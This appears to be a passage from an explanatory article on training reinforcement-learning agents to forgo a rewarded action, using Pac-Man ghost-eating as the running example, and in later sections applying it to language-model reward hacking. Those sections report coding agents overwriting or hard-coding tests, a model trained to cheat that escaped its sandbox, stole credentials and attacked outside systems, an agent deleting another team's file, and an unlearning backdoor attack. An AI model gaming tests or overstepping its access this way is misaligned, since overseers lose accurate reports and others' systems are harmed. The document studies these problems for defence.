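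Designers also need to raise exploration again, because they usually reduce it toward the end of training. Some games can start close to a scared ghost to give the agent practice moving away, as long as enough ordinary games remain to maintain its other skills. Training should continue after the agent stops eating ghosts, until it also stops chasing them.

How much time fine-tuning would save is unclear. Neufeld and colleagues trained their vegan agents from scratch, so their results don't show how quickly an agent that already eats ghosts would adapt. Their vegan DQN agents needed only an eighth as many training steps as the score-only ones, so fine-tuning may save less time than one might expect.

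### Repairing single decisions

Adam and Eiter leave the trained policy unchanged and correct the agent's decisions when it is about to break a rule. They call such a correction a policy fix. A planner searches a few steps ahead for the sequence of moves with the fewest violations, assuming the worst possible ghost moves. Among equally good plans, it selects the one closest to the agent's own ranking of moves. In the Pac-Man tests, the agent made the first move of the plan, and the planner then replanned from the new position.

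The planner uses answer set programming, in which the programmer describes a problem as a set of logical rules and a solver looks for solutions that satisfy them. Planning a whole game would take far too long, so Adam and Eiter limit how many steps and how much of the maze the planner considers. In the strict version, avoiding violations always comes first. For the experiments, they used a version that weighs violations heavily against the agent's preferences, so that the agent wouldn't get stuck when there was no plan without violations.

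The experiment used an agent that had learned to hunt the four ghosts in a maze of 28 by 27 cells. The table gives averages over 1,000 games, with the planner's range set to five cells around Pac-Man. The last column excludes the 200 points earned for each ghost eaten.

| Steps planned | Ghosts eaten | Games won | Score | Score without ghost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 81% | 2,581 | 2,125 |
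| 1 | 0.09 | 78% | 2,023 | 2,005 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 83% | 2,126 | 2,110 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 85% | 2,156 | 2,146 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 88% | 2,212 | 2,206 |

Adam and Eiter point out that planning one step ahead amounts to using the normative supervisor. This stopped nearly all the ghost-eating but made the agent worse at the rest of the game, as late filters tend to do. When planning six steps ahead, the agent played better than it had without a planner. It could see a trap or a blocked route in time to go another way, and it probably also benefited from leaving scared ghosts alone, since an eaten ghost comes back dangerous.

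In the 20-by-11 maze, the same method reduced ghosts eaten per game from 1.65 to 0.02 and raised the win rate from 92% to 95%. The score fell by 302 points, from 1,559 to 1,257, slightly less than the value of the ghosts the agent gave up. In the vegetarian version of that maze, the agent ate no forbidden ghosts.

Each fix in Pac-Man took at most 54 milliseconds on average, but the time rises quickly with more moving creatures. Adam and Eiter also tested a gardening game on a grid of 100 by 100 cells, where an agent on its way to a target kills any plant or frog it steps on. With 250 of each, the agent killed 6.8 per game without the planner. Planning four steps ahead lowered this to about 1.7 and took 1.4 seconds per move. Planning six steps ahead took 6.5 seconds and saved no more lives.

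Someone has to write a model of the game for the planner, including how the ghosts can move. The planner also has to keep running, because the underlying agent still hunts ghosts. Adam and Eiter describe the method as an interim solution until a new policy is ready.

### Training the network on the repairs

If the planner keeps correcting the same decisions, the policy could learn from the corrections. *OFTEN-DEEPRL* (Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues, 2025) uses policy fixes this way to train neural networks. Lopez-Miguel describes the method as a form of reinforcement learning from demonstrations, in which an agent learns from examples of good moves as well as from its own rewards. Here the examples come from the planner. This should help especially with a confident policy, because the agent doesn't have to discover by chance what to do instead of eating the ghost.

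*Efficient Open-world Reinforcement Learning via Knowledge Distillation and Autonomous Rule Discovery* describes a related method in which the agent infers rules from bad outcomes, such as moves that kill it immediately, and then trains its policy to follow them. The agent could learn to avoid dangerous ghosts this way, but it would find no rule against eating scared ones unless the designer had made eating them a bad outcome.

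Neufeld and colleagues compared the two planning methods with their own agents in the small maze, using the figures Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reported.

| Method | Ghosts eaten, vegan | Games won, vegan | Score, vegan | Forbidden ghosts eaten, vegetarian | Score, vegetarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 88% | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |
| Training on policy fixes | 0.06 | 89% | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
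| DQN, penalties from the start | 0.009 | 93% | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| PPO, penalties from the start | 0.005 | 89% | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |

With policy fixes alone, the agent still ate about one ghost every five games. Training on the fixes reduced this to one every 17 games, still several times the rate of agents trained with penalties from the start. Policy fixes worked much better in the larger mazes, where ghosts are easier to avoid, though the agents used there were also different.

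The comparison does not isolate the effect of starting from a trained policy, because Neufeld and colleagues trained their agents for more steps and had searched for a good penalty beforehand. The planning methods take longer per step and need a model of the game and its rules, whereas a penalty only requires a way to detect violations. The planning methods also handle only rules that apply at every moment, so they could not have handled the "hungry" rule, which has a deadline.

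Under the vegetarian rule, the network trained on policy fixes ate fewer forbidden ghosts than the DQN agents (0.03 against 0.053) but scored 75 points less. The PPO agents ate even fewer, but mostly because they avoided the permitted ghosts too. So training with penalties from the start does clearly better only on the simpler rule.

### Rules with their own Q-values

A designer who expects the rules to change can keep them separate from the score from the beginning. The merchant in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, which has separate Q-values for the score and for each rule, picks the action with the highest value of

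Q(s, a) + f₁p₁Q₁(s, a) + f₂p₂Q₂(s, a) + …

Here Q₁ is the negative of the expected discounted number of violations of the first rule, p₁ is the penalty for each violation, and f₁ is 1 while the rule is in force and 0 otherwise.

In the fourth position of the earlier example, eating the ghost is worth 254 points and incurs one violation, while leaving is worth 60 points and incurs none. With the vegan rule on and a penalty of 1,000, the agent compares −746 with 60 and leaves. With the rule off, it compares 254 with 60 and eats the ghost. Switching the rule on or off takes effect on the next move, without any training.

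The designer can switch permissions on and off in the same way. If there are several rules, the designer may have to recalculate the penalties after each change.

Switching the vegan rule off only partly restores ghost-eating, because the formula uses score values for the policy that the agent learned with the rule on. Under that policy, Pac-Man leaves when it reaches the ghost, so approaching the ghost is worth 54 points and leaving straight away is worth 60. With the rule off, Pac-Man will therefore eat a ghost beside it but won't go after one. It would need more training to hunt ghosts again, which is convenient for a designer who wants to restrain it.

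The method also requires further training for each new rule, because the designer can suspend and restore only rules for which the agent has learned Q-values. The 2026 Pac-Man agents don't let the designer suspend rules this way. Neufeld and colleagues merged all the penalties into one reward because they wanted to use standard deep reinforcement learning software, which to their knowledge doesn't support separate objectives.

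### Editing the network

Another approach is to find and weaken the part of the network that drives the hunting. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a network of 3.5 million weights that guides an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

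About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced the values in these channels with values from other mazes. At the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, the agent's most likely move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

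To make a maze-solving network less drawn to cheese, researchers ran it on the same maze with and without cheese and called the difference between the two sets of internal values the cheese vector. They then subtracted this vector each time the network chose a move. Across 100 mazes, this substantially lowered the probability that the agent turned toward the cheese, with no retraining. Adding the vector did not increase the agent's attraction to cheese.

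Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. Hiding ghosts this way would be a poor way to make a vegan agent, because an agent that can't detect ghosts will run into them, eating the scared ones by accident and losing the game to the others. A better vector might be the difference between a position with scared ghosts and the same position with dangerous ones. Subtracting it could make the agent treat every ghost as dangerous. At best, the agent would then resemble the "safe" agent from the filter experiments, which still ate a ghost occasionally.

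The edits also left some of the cheese-seeking in place. Mini and colleagues could send the agent toward a chosen spot by raising one number in a single channel, out of 32,768 numbers in that layer. The moves leading to the spot then had an average probability of about 0.65, which rose to about 0.70 when they raised one number in each of the 11 channels. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it. A designer who switched off the 11 channels could not assume the behaviour was gone.

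### Reinforcement unlearning

Machine unlearning has its roots in privacy law. When people withdraw their data, the owner of a trained model may have to remove the influence of that data as well. *UBA-ORL* (2026) distinguishes exact unlearning, which gives the same result as retraining without the data, from approximate unlearning, which only comes close. (The name "reinforcement unlearning" can also mean using reinforcement learning to make language models forget something, as in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026).)

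Exact unlearning can in theory take much less computation than retraining. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) presents a learner in which a small number ρ (rho) limits how much the results depend on any one user. Removing a user then takes, on average, a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed to retrain, where T is the number of episodes. With a million episodes and ρ at 0.01, that is about 4%. However, the agent learns more slowly. The proven limit on the reward lost during training includes a term that grows with 1/ρ and with the square of the number of states. Even the small Pac-Man maze has far too many states for this guarantee to be useful in practice.

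Deleting every game in which the agent ate a ghost would not produce a vegan agent. The score-only agents ate nearly all the available ghosts, so hardly any games would remain, and those would contain no evidence that eating ghosts is bad. Agents trained under a filter similarly lacked this evidence, and many of them ate ghosts once the filter was removed. The vegan agents learned to abstain because they were penalized for eating ghosts in training.

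Ye and colleagues have a different aim, which is to make an agent forget a whole environment, such as the layout of a customer's home. They count the environment as forgotten if the agent performs badly there, whether or not it matches a retrained agent. In their first method, the agent explores the environment at random, because a trained agent would go straight to its goal and collect too little experience. The program then fine-tunes the network to make two quantities small:

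- the size of the Q-values in the environment to be forgotten
- the change in the Q-values everywhere else

Ye and colleagues' other method changes the environment, for example by adding false obstacles, and trains the agent in the altered version until its old knowledge is useless. They expect this to do less damage elsewhere than the first method, in which the agent may start to forget before the protection for its other skills takes effect, and can lose some of those skills. Reversing the sign of every reward would teach a Pac-Man agent to lose, and they warn against it because it disrupts the agent's behaviour in all environments.

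If a designer used the first method on every position with a scared ghost, all five actions would end up with values near zero, and the agent would choose more or less at random. It would lose the ability to hunt without learning to abstain, and with a scared ghost in the next cell, it would still move into that cell about one time in five.

The protective half of the method is more useful. A designer could fine-tune the ghost-eating agent with a penalty for eating ghosts while keeping its Q-values close to the old ones wherever ghosts don't matter. It is hard to decide where ghosts don't matter, though. The old value of heading for a power pellet includes the reward for ghosts the agent expected to eat afterwards, so protecting that value would keep the agent heading for pellets as if it were still going to eat ghosts.

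Unlearning also creates security risks. *UBA-ORL* studies attacks on agents that learn from fixed recordings. The attacker plants a hidden behaviour that becomes active only when the owner carries out a deletion request.

### Erasure and suppression

When a designer removes the planner, switches off a rule or stops subtracting a vector, any hunting behaviour still in the policy can return on the next move. Fine-tuning lasts longer because it changes the weights, which stay fixed once the agent stops learning. But if the agent keeps learning after the penalty ends, it may rediscover that ghosts are worth 200 points.

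The earlier example shows roughly how long this takes. If the designer stopped fine-tuning after three ghosts, as soon as leaving had become the better choice, the value of eating would be −17. Without the penalty, each ghost eaten raises that value a tenth of the way back toward 254, so it is above 60 again after four ghosts. If the designer had continued until the value reached −746, getting back above 60 would take 16 ghosts.

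The agent would eat these ghosts only through random exploration. If 5% of its moves are random, spread evenly over five actions, it tries eating on 1% of its visits to that position. The habit would return after about 400 visits in the first case and 1,600 in the second. Longer fine-tuning delays the return but can't prevent it, because the game still rewards eating ghosts. The habit would probably return sooner in a neural network, since eating one ghost by chance also raises the estimated value of eating ghosts elsewhere.

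There is reason to think that fine-tuning mostly suppresses the behaviour. A network that has learned to hunt contains features for recognising scared ghosts and finding routes to them, and a penalty creates no pressure to remove them. The agent still needs some of these features to avoid ghosts or to tell a blue one from an orange one. Several parts of the maze network tracked the cheese at once, which suggests that training can change an agent's choices while leaving much of the machinery behind them intact. Ye and colleagues note that an agent can regain a forgotten environment through fine-tuning, though they describe this as learning it as if it were new.

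However, fine-tuning erases the old estimates for fetching power pellets and approaching ghosts once the penalty has spread through the chain, because a DQN agent keeps no separate copy of its old Q-values. To hunt again, the agent has to rebuild those estimates one step at a time, as it did when it first learned.

A designer could measure how much of the hunting skill survives fine-tuning by removing the penalty and training three agents on the score alone: a fine-tuned hunter, a vegan agent trained from scratch, and a new agent. If the former hunter reached three ghosts per game much sooner than the vegan agent trained from scratch, its old skill must have survived. The comparison by Neufeld and colleagues doesn't measure this, because it counts ghosts only while the rule is in force. Without such a measurement, it is safer to assume the habit can come back quickly and to keep the penalty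 for as long as the agent is learning.

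## Text games and language models

A short rule is enough to define ghost-eating. In a text adventure, where the player types commands in ordinary language, there are too many ways to do harm for a designer to list them all. Designers of coding agents have a similar problem, because a program can pass its tests without solving the task, in ways nobody anticipated. In both settings, the designer needs a detector that can classify new cases, and the detector will make mistakes.

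### Labelling harm in text adventures

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduces Jiminy Cricket, a benchmark built from 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every line where something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Murder counts as 3, theft as 2 and attempted theft as 1. The labels don't account for justifications, so a theft is labeled the same way even if it saves someone's life.

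The games reward some immoral actions, as Pac-Man rewards eating ghosts. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. In other cases, a game may give no points for helping an old man and deduct none for trying to injure a butler. The agent then has no incentive either to do harm or to avoid it.

In the experiments, a small language model suggested commands and the agent chose among them by Q-value. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a method that would work in games without labels, so they kept the labels for scoring and gave the agent a classifier trained on everyday moral judgements. Whenever the classifier flagged a command, the program subtracted 10 from its Q-value, which in practice banned it. They also tried subtracting 0.5 points from the reward, and repeated both methods with the true labels in place of the classifier. In the table, harm is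 the sum of the seriousness scores over an episode of up to 100 commands.

| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Game score only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Lowered Q-values, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Lowered Q-values, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

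Lowering the Q-values with the classifier reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of progress. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the total reduction, and harm increased in three others. Using the true labels instead removed nearly all the harm, so most of the remaining harm came from the classifier's errors. The classifier scored only 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement, and it received each command as a single sentence with no description of the scene. In *Zork I*, for example, dropping a bird's nest while up a tree counts as mild harm to others, but the classifier would have received only "I drop nest."

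Penalizing harmful actions in the reward worked less well than lowering their Q-values, even with perfect labels. The penalty was probably too small to outweigh the points that some of these actions earn, as a 150-point penalty is in Pac-Man.

These agents completed less than 4% of the games, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave later on. The experts finished every game and caused 14.12 points of harm per episode, although their walkthroughs mostly avoided needless harm. A limit of zero harm would probably stop an agent from finishing many of the games, whereas Pac-Man can always win without eating a ghost.

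The labels are also open to dispute, unlike the question of whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost. *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022) reports that crowd workers considered 81% of the labelled situations they were shown morally significant in context.

In 2023, Pan and others introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that also tracks how much power an agent gains and how much it lowers other characters' wellbeing. They had the language model GPT-4 write the labels, which were about as good as people's, according to *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 could also play the games while following social norms, though it scored lower than a reinforcement-learning agent.

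### When a strict limit looks only one move ahead

Li and colleagues object that lowering a command's Q-value by a fixed amount doesn't account for what the command leads to. Suppose an agent can either lie to a guard to get a key, or go in without the key and then have to steal three times. Both routes earn the same score. The program subtracts 10 from the Q-value of lying because it is a violation, but subtracts nothing for going in, which is harmless in itself, so the agent goes in. Every command available inside is a theft, so the program lowers all the Q-values equally and the deduction no longer affects the choice.

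A designer can avoid this by counting future violations too. With γ at 0.9 and every violation counting as 1, the discounted total is 1 for lying and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 for going in, so the agent should lie. Making the one-move deduction larger would only make the agent more certain to choose the worse route. It could also prevent the agent from doing good deeds that are possible only after a minor wrong. The normative supervisor in Pac-Man had the same weakness when it let the agent walk into a corridor between two scared ghosts.

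An ordinary penalty in the reward avoids this problem because Q-values include later penalties. Li and colleagues instead trained a separate network to predict future immorality from the human labels, treating every harmful act as equally bad. They then trained the agent with an ordinary multiplier on that prediction.

The tests covered five of the Jiminy Cricket games, with three runs per setting, and the results appear only as curves. In *Zork I* and *Witness*, the agent did less harm than an unconstrained one but also scored less. In *Suspect*, it did less harm for the same score. Changing the multiplier's starting value between 5 and 10 made less difference than changing the fixed deduction between 5 and 10, so the designer has less to tune.

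It is hard to tell how much of this was due to looking further ahead, because the comparison with the fixed deduction also changed the learning algorithm, and no experiment isolated choices like the one between lying and stealing. The multiplier also had little room to adapt because its step size was 0.0001. If predicted immorality exceeded the limit by 0.5 on average, 15,000 updates would have raised the multiplier by only 0.75. A version that also tuned the step size did less harm in *Witness* from both starting values of the multiplier, but in *Moonmist* it helped only when the multiplier started at 10.

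### Coding agents that game their tests

Developers often train language models to write code by rewarding them when the code passes a set of tests. A model can pass by solving the problem, by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers, or by interfering with the tests. Researchers call the last two reward hacking, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes as converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

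| | Vegan Pac-Man | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | Game score | Passing the tests |
| Unwanted action | Eating a ghost | Passing without solving the problem |
| Detector | Check for a collision with a scared ghost | Hidden tests, another model or a human reader |
| Penalty | Points deducted per ghost | Reward deducted per detected cheat |

The comparison with ghost-eating is imperfect because nobody intends to reward a program for fooling its tests. Fooling them is closer to the case of the boat that went round in circles, and in principle a better reward would prevent it. But developers train on many tasks and can't find every loophole, so they also need ways to discourage cheating that still earns reward.

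*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment that closely resembles the Pac-Man work. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medium and hard programming problems. They deliberately left a loophole that let the model's answer replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named the function but didn't mention the loophole. Before training, the model cheated or tried to in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps, and after 200 steps it cheated in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the function.

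The researchers then added a detector that was always right and a penalty for cheating equal to the reward for passing. Cheating stayed at about 0%. The model also solved more problems than one trained without the loophole, much as vegan Pac-Man agents won more games than hunters. The explanation must be different here, and the researchers aren't sure what it is.

They also tried excluding detected cheats from training instead of penalizing them. Even with a perfect detector, cheating gradually rose to 0.9%, because the model kept trying to replace the tests in answers that were otherwise correct. Pac-Man agents trained under a filter also had no penalty to learn from.

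### How accurate a detector has to be

Suppose passing the tests earns R, the penalty is p, and the detector catches a fraction d of cheats but also flags a fraction f of honest answers. The average rewards are:

- Honest and correct: R − fp
- Cheating: R − dp
- Honest but wrong: −fp

Cheating is the worst of the three only if

p > R / (d − f)

A detector that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer has d = 0.9 and f = 0.1, so the penalty must exceed 1.25R. At 70% accuracy, the penalty must exceed 2.5R. If the detector flags cheats and honest answers equally often, no penalty is large enough.

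The penalty in the experiment was exactly R, which is too small for either of these detectors. With the 90% detector, a cheat earned 0.1R on average and an honest failure lost 0.1R. The training method reinforces answers that score above average. If a fraction c of the answers are honest and correct and the rest are honest failures, the average score is (c − 0.1)R, so a rare cheat is reinforced only when c is below 20%. With the 70% detector, the threshold is 60%.

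The results only loosely matched this reasoning. With the 90% detector, one of three training runs learned to cheat, and the average cheating rate was 15%. The 70% detector should have done worse, yet none of its runs with the penalty did the same. With three runs per setting, this could easily be luck. Most runs ended with the model either not cheating at all or cheating 40% to 60% of the time, so the researchers could have learned very little from a single run.

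More realistic detectors gave mixed results. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal values, was right only 80% of the time, but penalizing the answers it flagged kept cheating at 0%. Another language model, used as a judge, was right about half the time during training. It caught 85% to 95% of cheats, and the penalty still gave some protection, but the many false alarms made the model being trained worse at programming. When the researchers instead used the judge to leave flagged answers out of training, the model learned to cheat in two of three runs.

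Penalizing detected cheating also makes undetected cheating relatively more rewarding, so training can favour whatever the detector misses.

Researchers disagree about how good these detectors can be. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests, a language-model judge and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. The judge in *Steering RL Training* was a cheaper model that gave one quick verdict per answer, and the model it evaluated was changing during training, which may explain the difference.

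Unlike in Pac-Man, the score is a poor substitute for a detector here. The evaluation organisation METR first looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3 model in runs with unusually high scores. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that METR then read every run on three groups of tasks and found far more examples, because many attempts to cheat had failed.

### Better tests

Closing a loophole is like removing the 200 points for eating a ghost. When Qwen3-4B trained on the same problems without the loophole, it cheated about 0% of the time. The loophole existed because the program defined the tests before running the model's code, which could then overwrite them. Defining the tests afterwards, where the code couldn't change them, would be enough to close it.

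Removing the points works better for language models than in Pac-Man, where the agent may still eat a ghost that is in its way. A model gains nothing by replacing tests that no longer count, though it still gains from any other loophole, and each new task may introduce one.

Better tests can also make it easier to tell a real solution from a cheat. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) gave a model one visible test per problem and kept two more hidden. An answer that passed only the visible test counted as a cheat. If the reward depended on all three tests, memorising the answer to the visible one would earn no reward, though a model could still cheat by finding the hidden tests.

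Blocking individual actions is less reliable here than in Pac-Man, where the agent has only five moves. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) mentions a case where developers blocked certain actions and the agents tried to get the same result with other commands.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions but leaves the flawed reward or examples as they are. The prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, and the developer removes that request before people use the model. The idea is that a model told to cheat is less likely to learn cheating as its normal behaviour.

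Wichers and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on fixed examples, without reinforcement learning. In the coding experiment, every training example was a cheat that hard-coded the answer to the visible test. They added an instruction to the prompts to write code that passes that test and fails on other inputs. With two of the four wordings, the model solved more problems than before training, presumably because it had learned how to follow instructions and format its code. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so changing the prompt was not enough by itself.

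They found similar effects in three other tests:

- A model rating restaurant reviews learned from data in which every review that mentioned ambience was positive. Telling it to rate such reviews higher made it rely less on ambience afterwards.
- A model saw only conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was right. Telling it that the user was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong answers later.
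- A model learned from persuasive but abusive replies on Reddit. Four of five instructions to be abusive made its later replies less so.

The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In the maths test, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. It helps to choose instructions that already produce the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of the five cases, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it protected the model was between 0.57 and 0.90. This way of choosing failed in the fifth case because no instruction made the untrained model cheat, although some protected it anyway.

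Inoculation worked less well with reinforcement learning in *Steering RL Training*. Some runs ended with little cheating, and others with almost as much as without inoculation. The prompt that prevented cheating best also reduced coding ability most. One difference is that Wichers and colleagues trained on fixed examples, whereas the model in *Steering RL Training* had to discover the cheat itself and could keep practising it for the rest of training.

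This method has no good equivalent in Pac-Man. If a designer gave the agent an extra input meaning "ghost-eating is allowed", left it on throughout training and switched it off afterwards, the agent would probably keep eating ghosts. It would never have been trained with the input off, so it could not have learned what the input meant. A language model, by contrast, can already distinguish a request to cheat from a request to solve a problem.

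Inoculation may also suppress a behaviour without erasing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tests a GPT-4.1 model that was told it was a malicious, evil assistant while being fine-tuned on insecure code. Earlier work had found that this instruction keeps the model from generalising from bad code to bad behaviour in ordinary conversation. In the new tests, the inoculated model still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a harmless one.

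### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

A Pac-Man agent that learns to eat ghosts may eat them wherever it can, but it can't do anything worse. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what a capable language model learns when rewarded for cheating. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 environments from the company's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. They consider this a plausible picture of what could happen in normal training if Anthropic made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

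The model learned to cheat on those tasks, then behaved much worse on others. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Where there was no obvious grader, the trained model behaved well, and the researchers found no sign of self-preservation or of seeking reward beyond the current task. Ordinary tests of behaviour often have no grader, so they can easily miss the problem.

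Anthropic released the study on August 31, 2026, after several incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls it early research into how such behaviour arises. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training is a plausible contributor to incidents like these, but studying a model deliberately trained to cheat can't show that cheating caused them. They recommend looking for loopholes before training, reading training records, and using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from any cheating these steps miss.

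Language models can also pick up cheating without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of those that saw a cheat rejected by an AI reviewer, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, with no earlier work to look at, 70% of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A Pac-Man agent changes its policy only through training, so its designer need not worry about what it sees other agents do.

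### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched on December 1, 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The rates below for GPT and Gemini 4 models come from the tracker's page, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

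| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The tracker also counts behavior other than cheating on tests. In one example from Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The large differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, but the tracker does not show how the better models were trained.

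The rate also depends heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under each of three prompts and checked all 1,518 records individually. Without any instruction about cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of attempts. They passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating to 8.5%. Asking a Pac-Man agent to stop eating ghosts would have no such effect. Even under the strictest prompt, however, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and in four models, instructions against cheating made it more common.

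## Checking that the agent forgoes the action

A cheating rate depends on how many chances to cheat the test offers, and the number of ghosts eaten per game has the same weakness. An agent that never eats a power pellet gets a perfect result without ever passing up a ghost. Pac-Man games are quick to run and the program can record every event, so a designer can afford a more careful test:

1. Stop training, and run the policy exactly as people will use it.
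2. Play at least 10,000 new games in the training maze, recording wins, ghosts eaten and opportunities to eat one.
3. Do the same with several policies trained separately on the same settings.
4. Change the maze, the ghosts and other conditions, one at a time.
5. Replay the violations to find out whether the agent could have avoided them.

### Violations per opportunity

An opportunity begins when a scared ghost comes close enough that at least one of Pac-Man's legal moves could lead to eating it and at least one could not. It ends when Pac-Man eats the ghost, the ghost moves out of reach, or the ghost stops being scared. Stopping counts as a move. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) forbids standing still when a scared ghost could walk into Pac-Man, because the game also treats that as eating the ghost.

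The encounter counts as one opportunity, however long it lasts. If each move counted as one, an agent could lower its violation rate by staying next to scared ghosts. Positions where every move could lead to eating a ghost belong in a separate count, since the agent has no way to comply.

Suppose two agents each play 1,000 games.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosts eaten | 10 | 10 |
| Ghosts eaten per game | 0.01 | 0.01 |
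| Opportunities | 4,000 | 20 |
| Ghosts eaten per opportunity | 0.25% | 50% |

Agent A eats power pellets but almost never eats the ghosts afterward. Agent B rarely eats a power pellet, but when it does, it eats half the ghosts it could catch. If every game began with the ghosts already scared and offered four chances to eat one, A would eat about one ghost per 100 games and B about two per game.

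The published Pac-Man results don't separate these two cases. To compare penalties, Neufeld and colleagues divide the number of violations by the largest number possible in a game. In their maze, that maximum is four whether or not the agent eats a power pellet.

Agent B's rate is also very uncertain, because 10 violations in 20 opportunities are compatible with any true rate from about 27% to 73%. Starting some test games with the ghosts already scared would quickly provide more opportunities.

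### How many games

If an agent breaks the rule in a fraction π of its games, the probability that it plays n independent games without a violation is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of π that makes this probability 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the solution for medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

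If the agent plays 10,000 games without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is 3 games in 10,000. One game with a violation raises the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000. No number of games can show that the rate is zero, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million games without a violation.

An agent that eats no ghosts in 100 games, the number of games Noothigattu and colleagues used, could still have a violation rate of up to 3%. The vegan PPO agents ate 0.0048 ghosts per game, so they would finish 100 games without a violation about 62% of the time.

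Comparing two agents takes even more games. The vegan DQN agents ate 0.0089 ghosts per game, so in 1,000 games they would eat about nine ghosts and the other kind of agent about five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 10,000 games the counts would be about 89 and 48, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

The formula applies only to independent trials, so n should be the number of games. Opportunities within a game are not independent, because one power pellet scares both ghosts and a bad position can lead to two violations in a row.

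The limit also assumes that the detector catches every violation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find a count of zero to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for harm. If the detector misses half the violations, the true limit after 10,000 games with no detected violations is 6 in 10,000. In Pac-Man, the detector is easy to check against the final score, which, after subtracting the points for pellets, steps and winning or losing, must equal 200 times the number of ghosts eaten.

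Even with perfect detection, the limit holds only for that policy in that maze, with ghosts that move in the same way.

### Why one policy is not enough

Training starts from random network weights and continues through random games, so two runs with identical settings produce different policies. The two policies may behave alike in the training maze but differently elsewhere.

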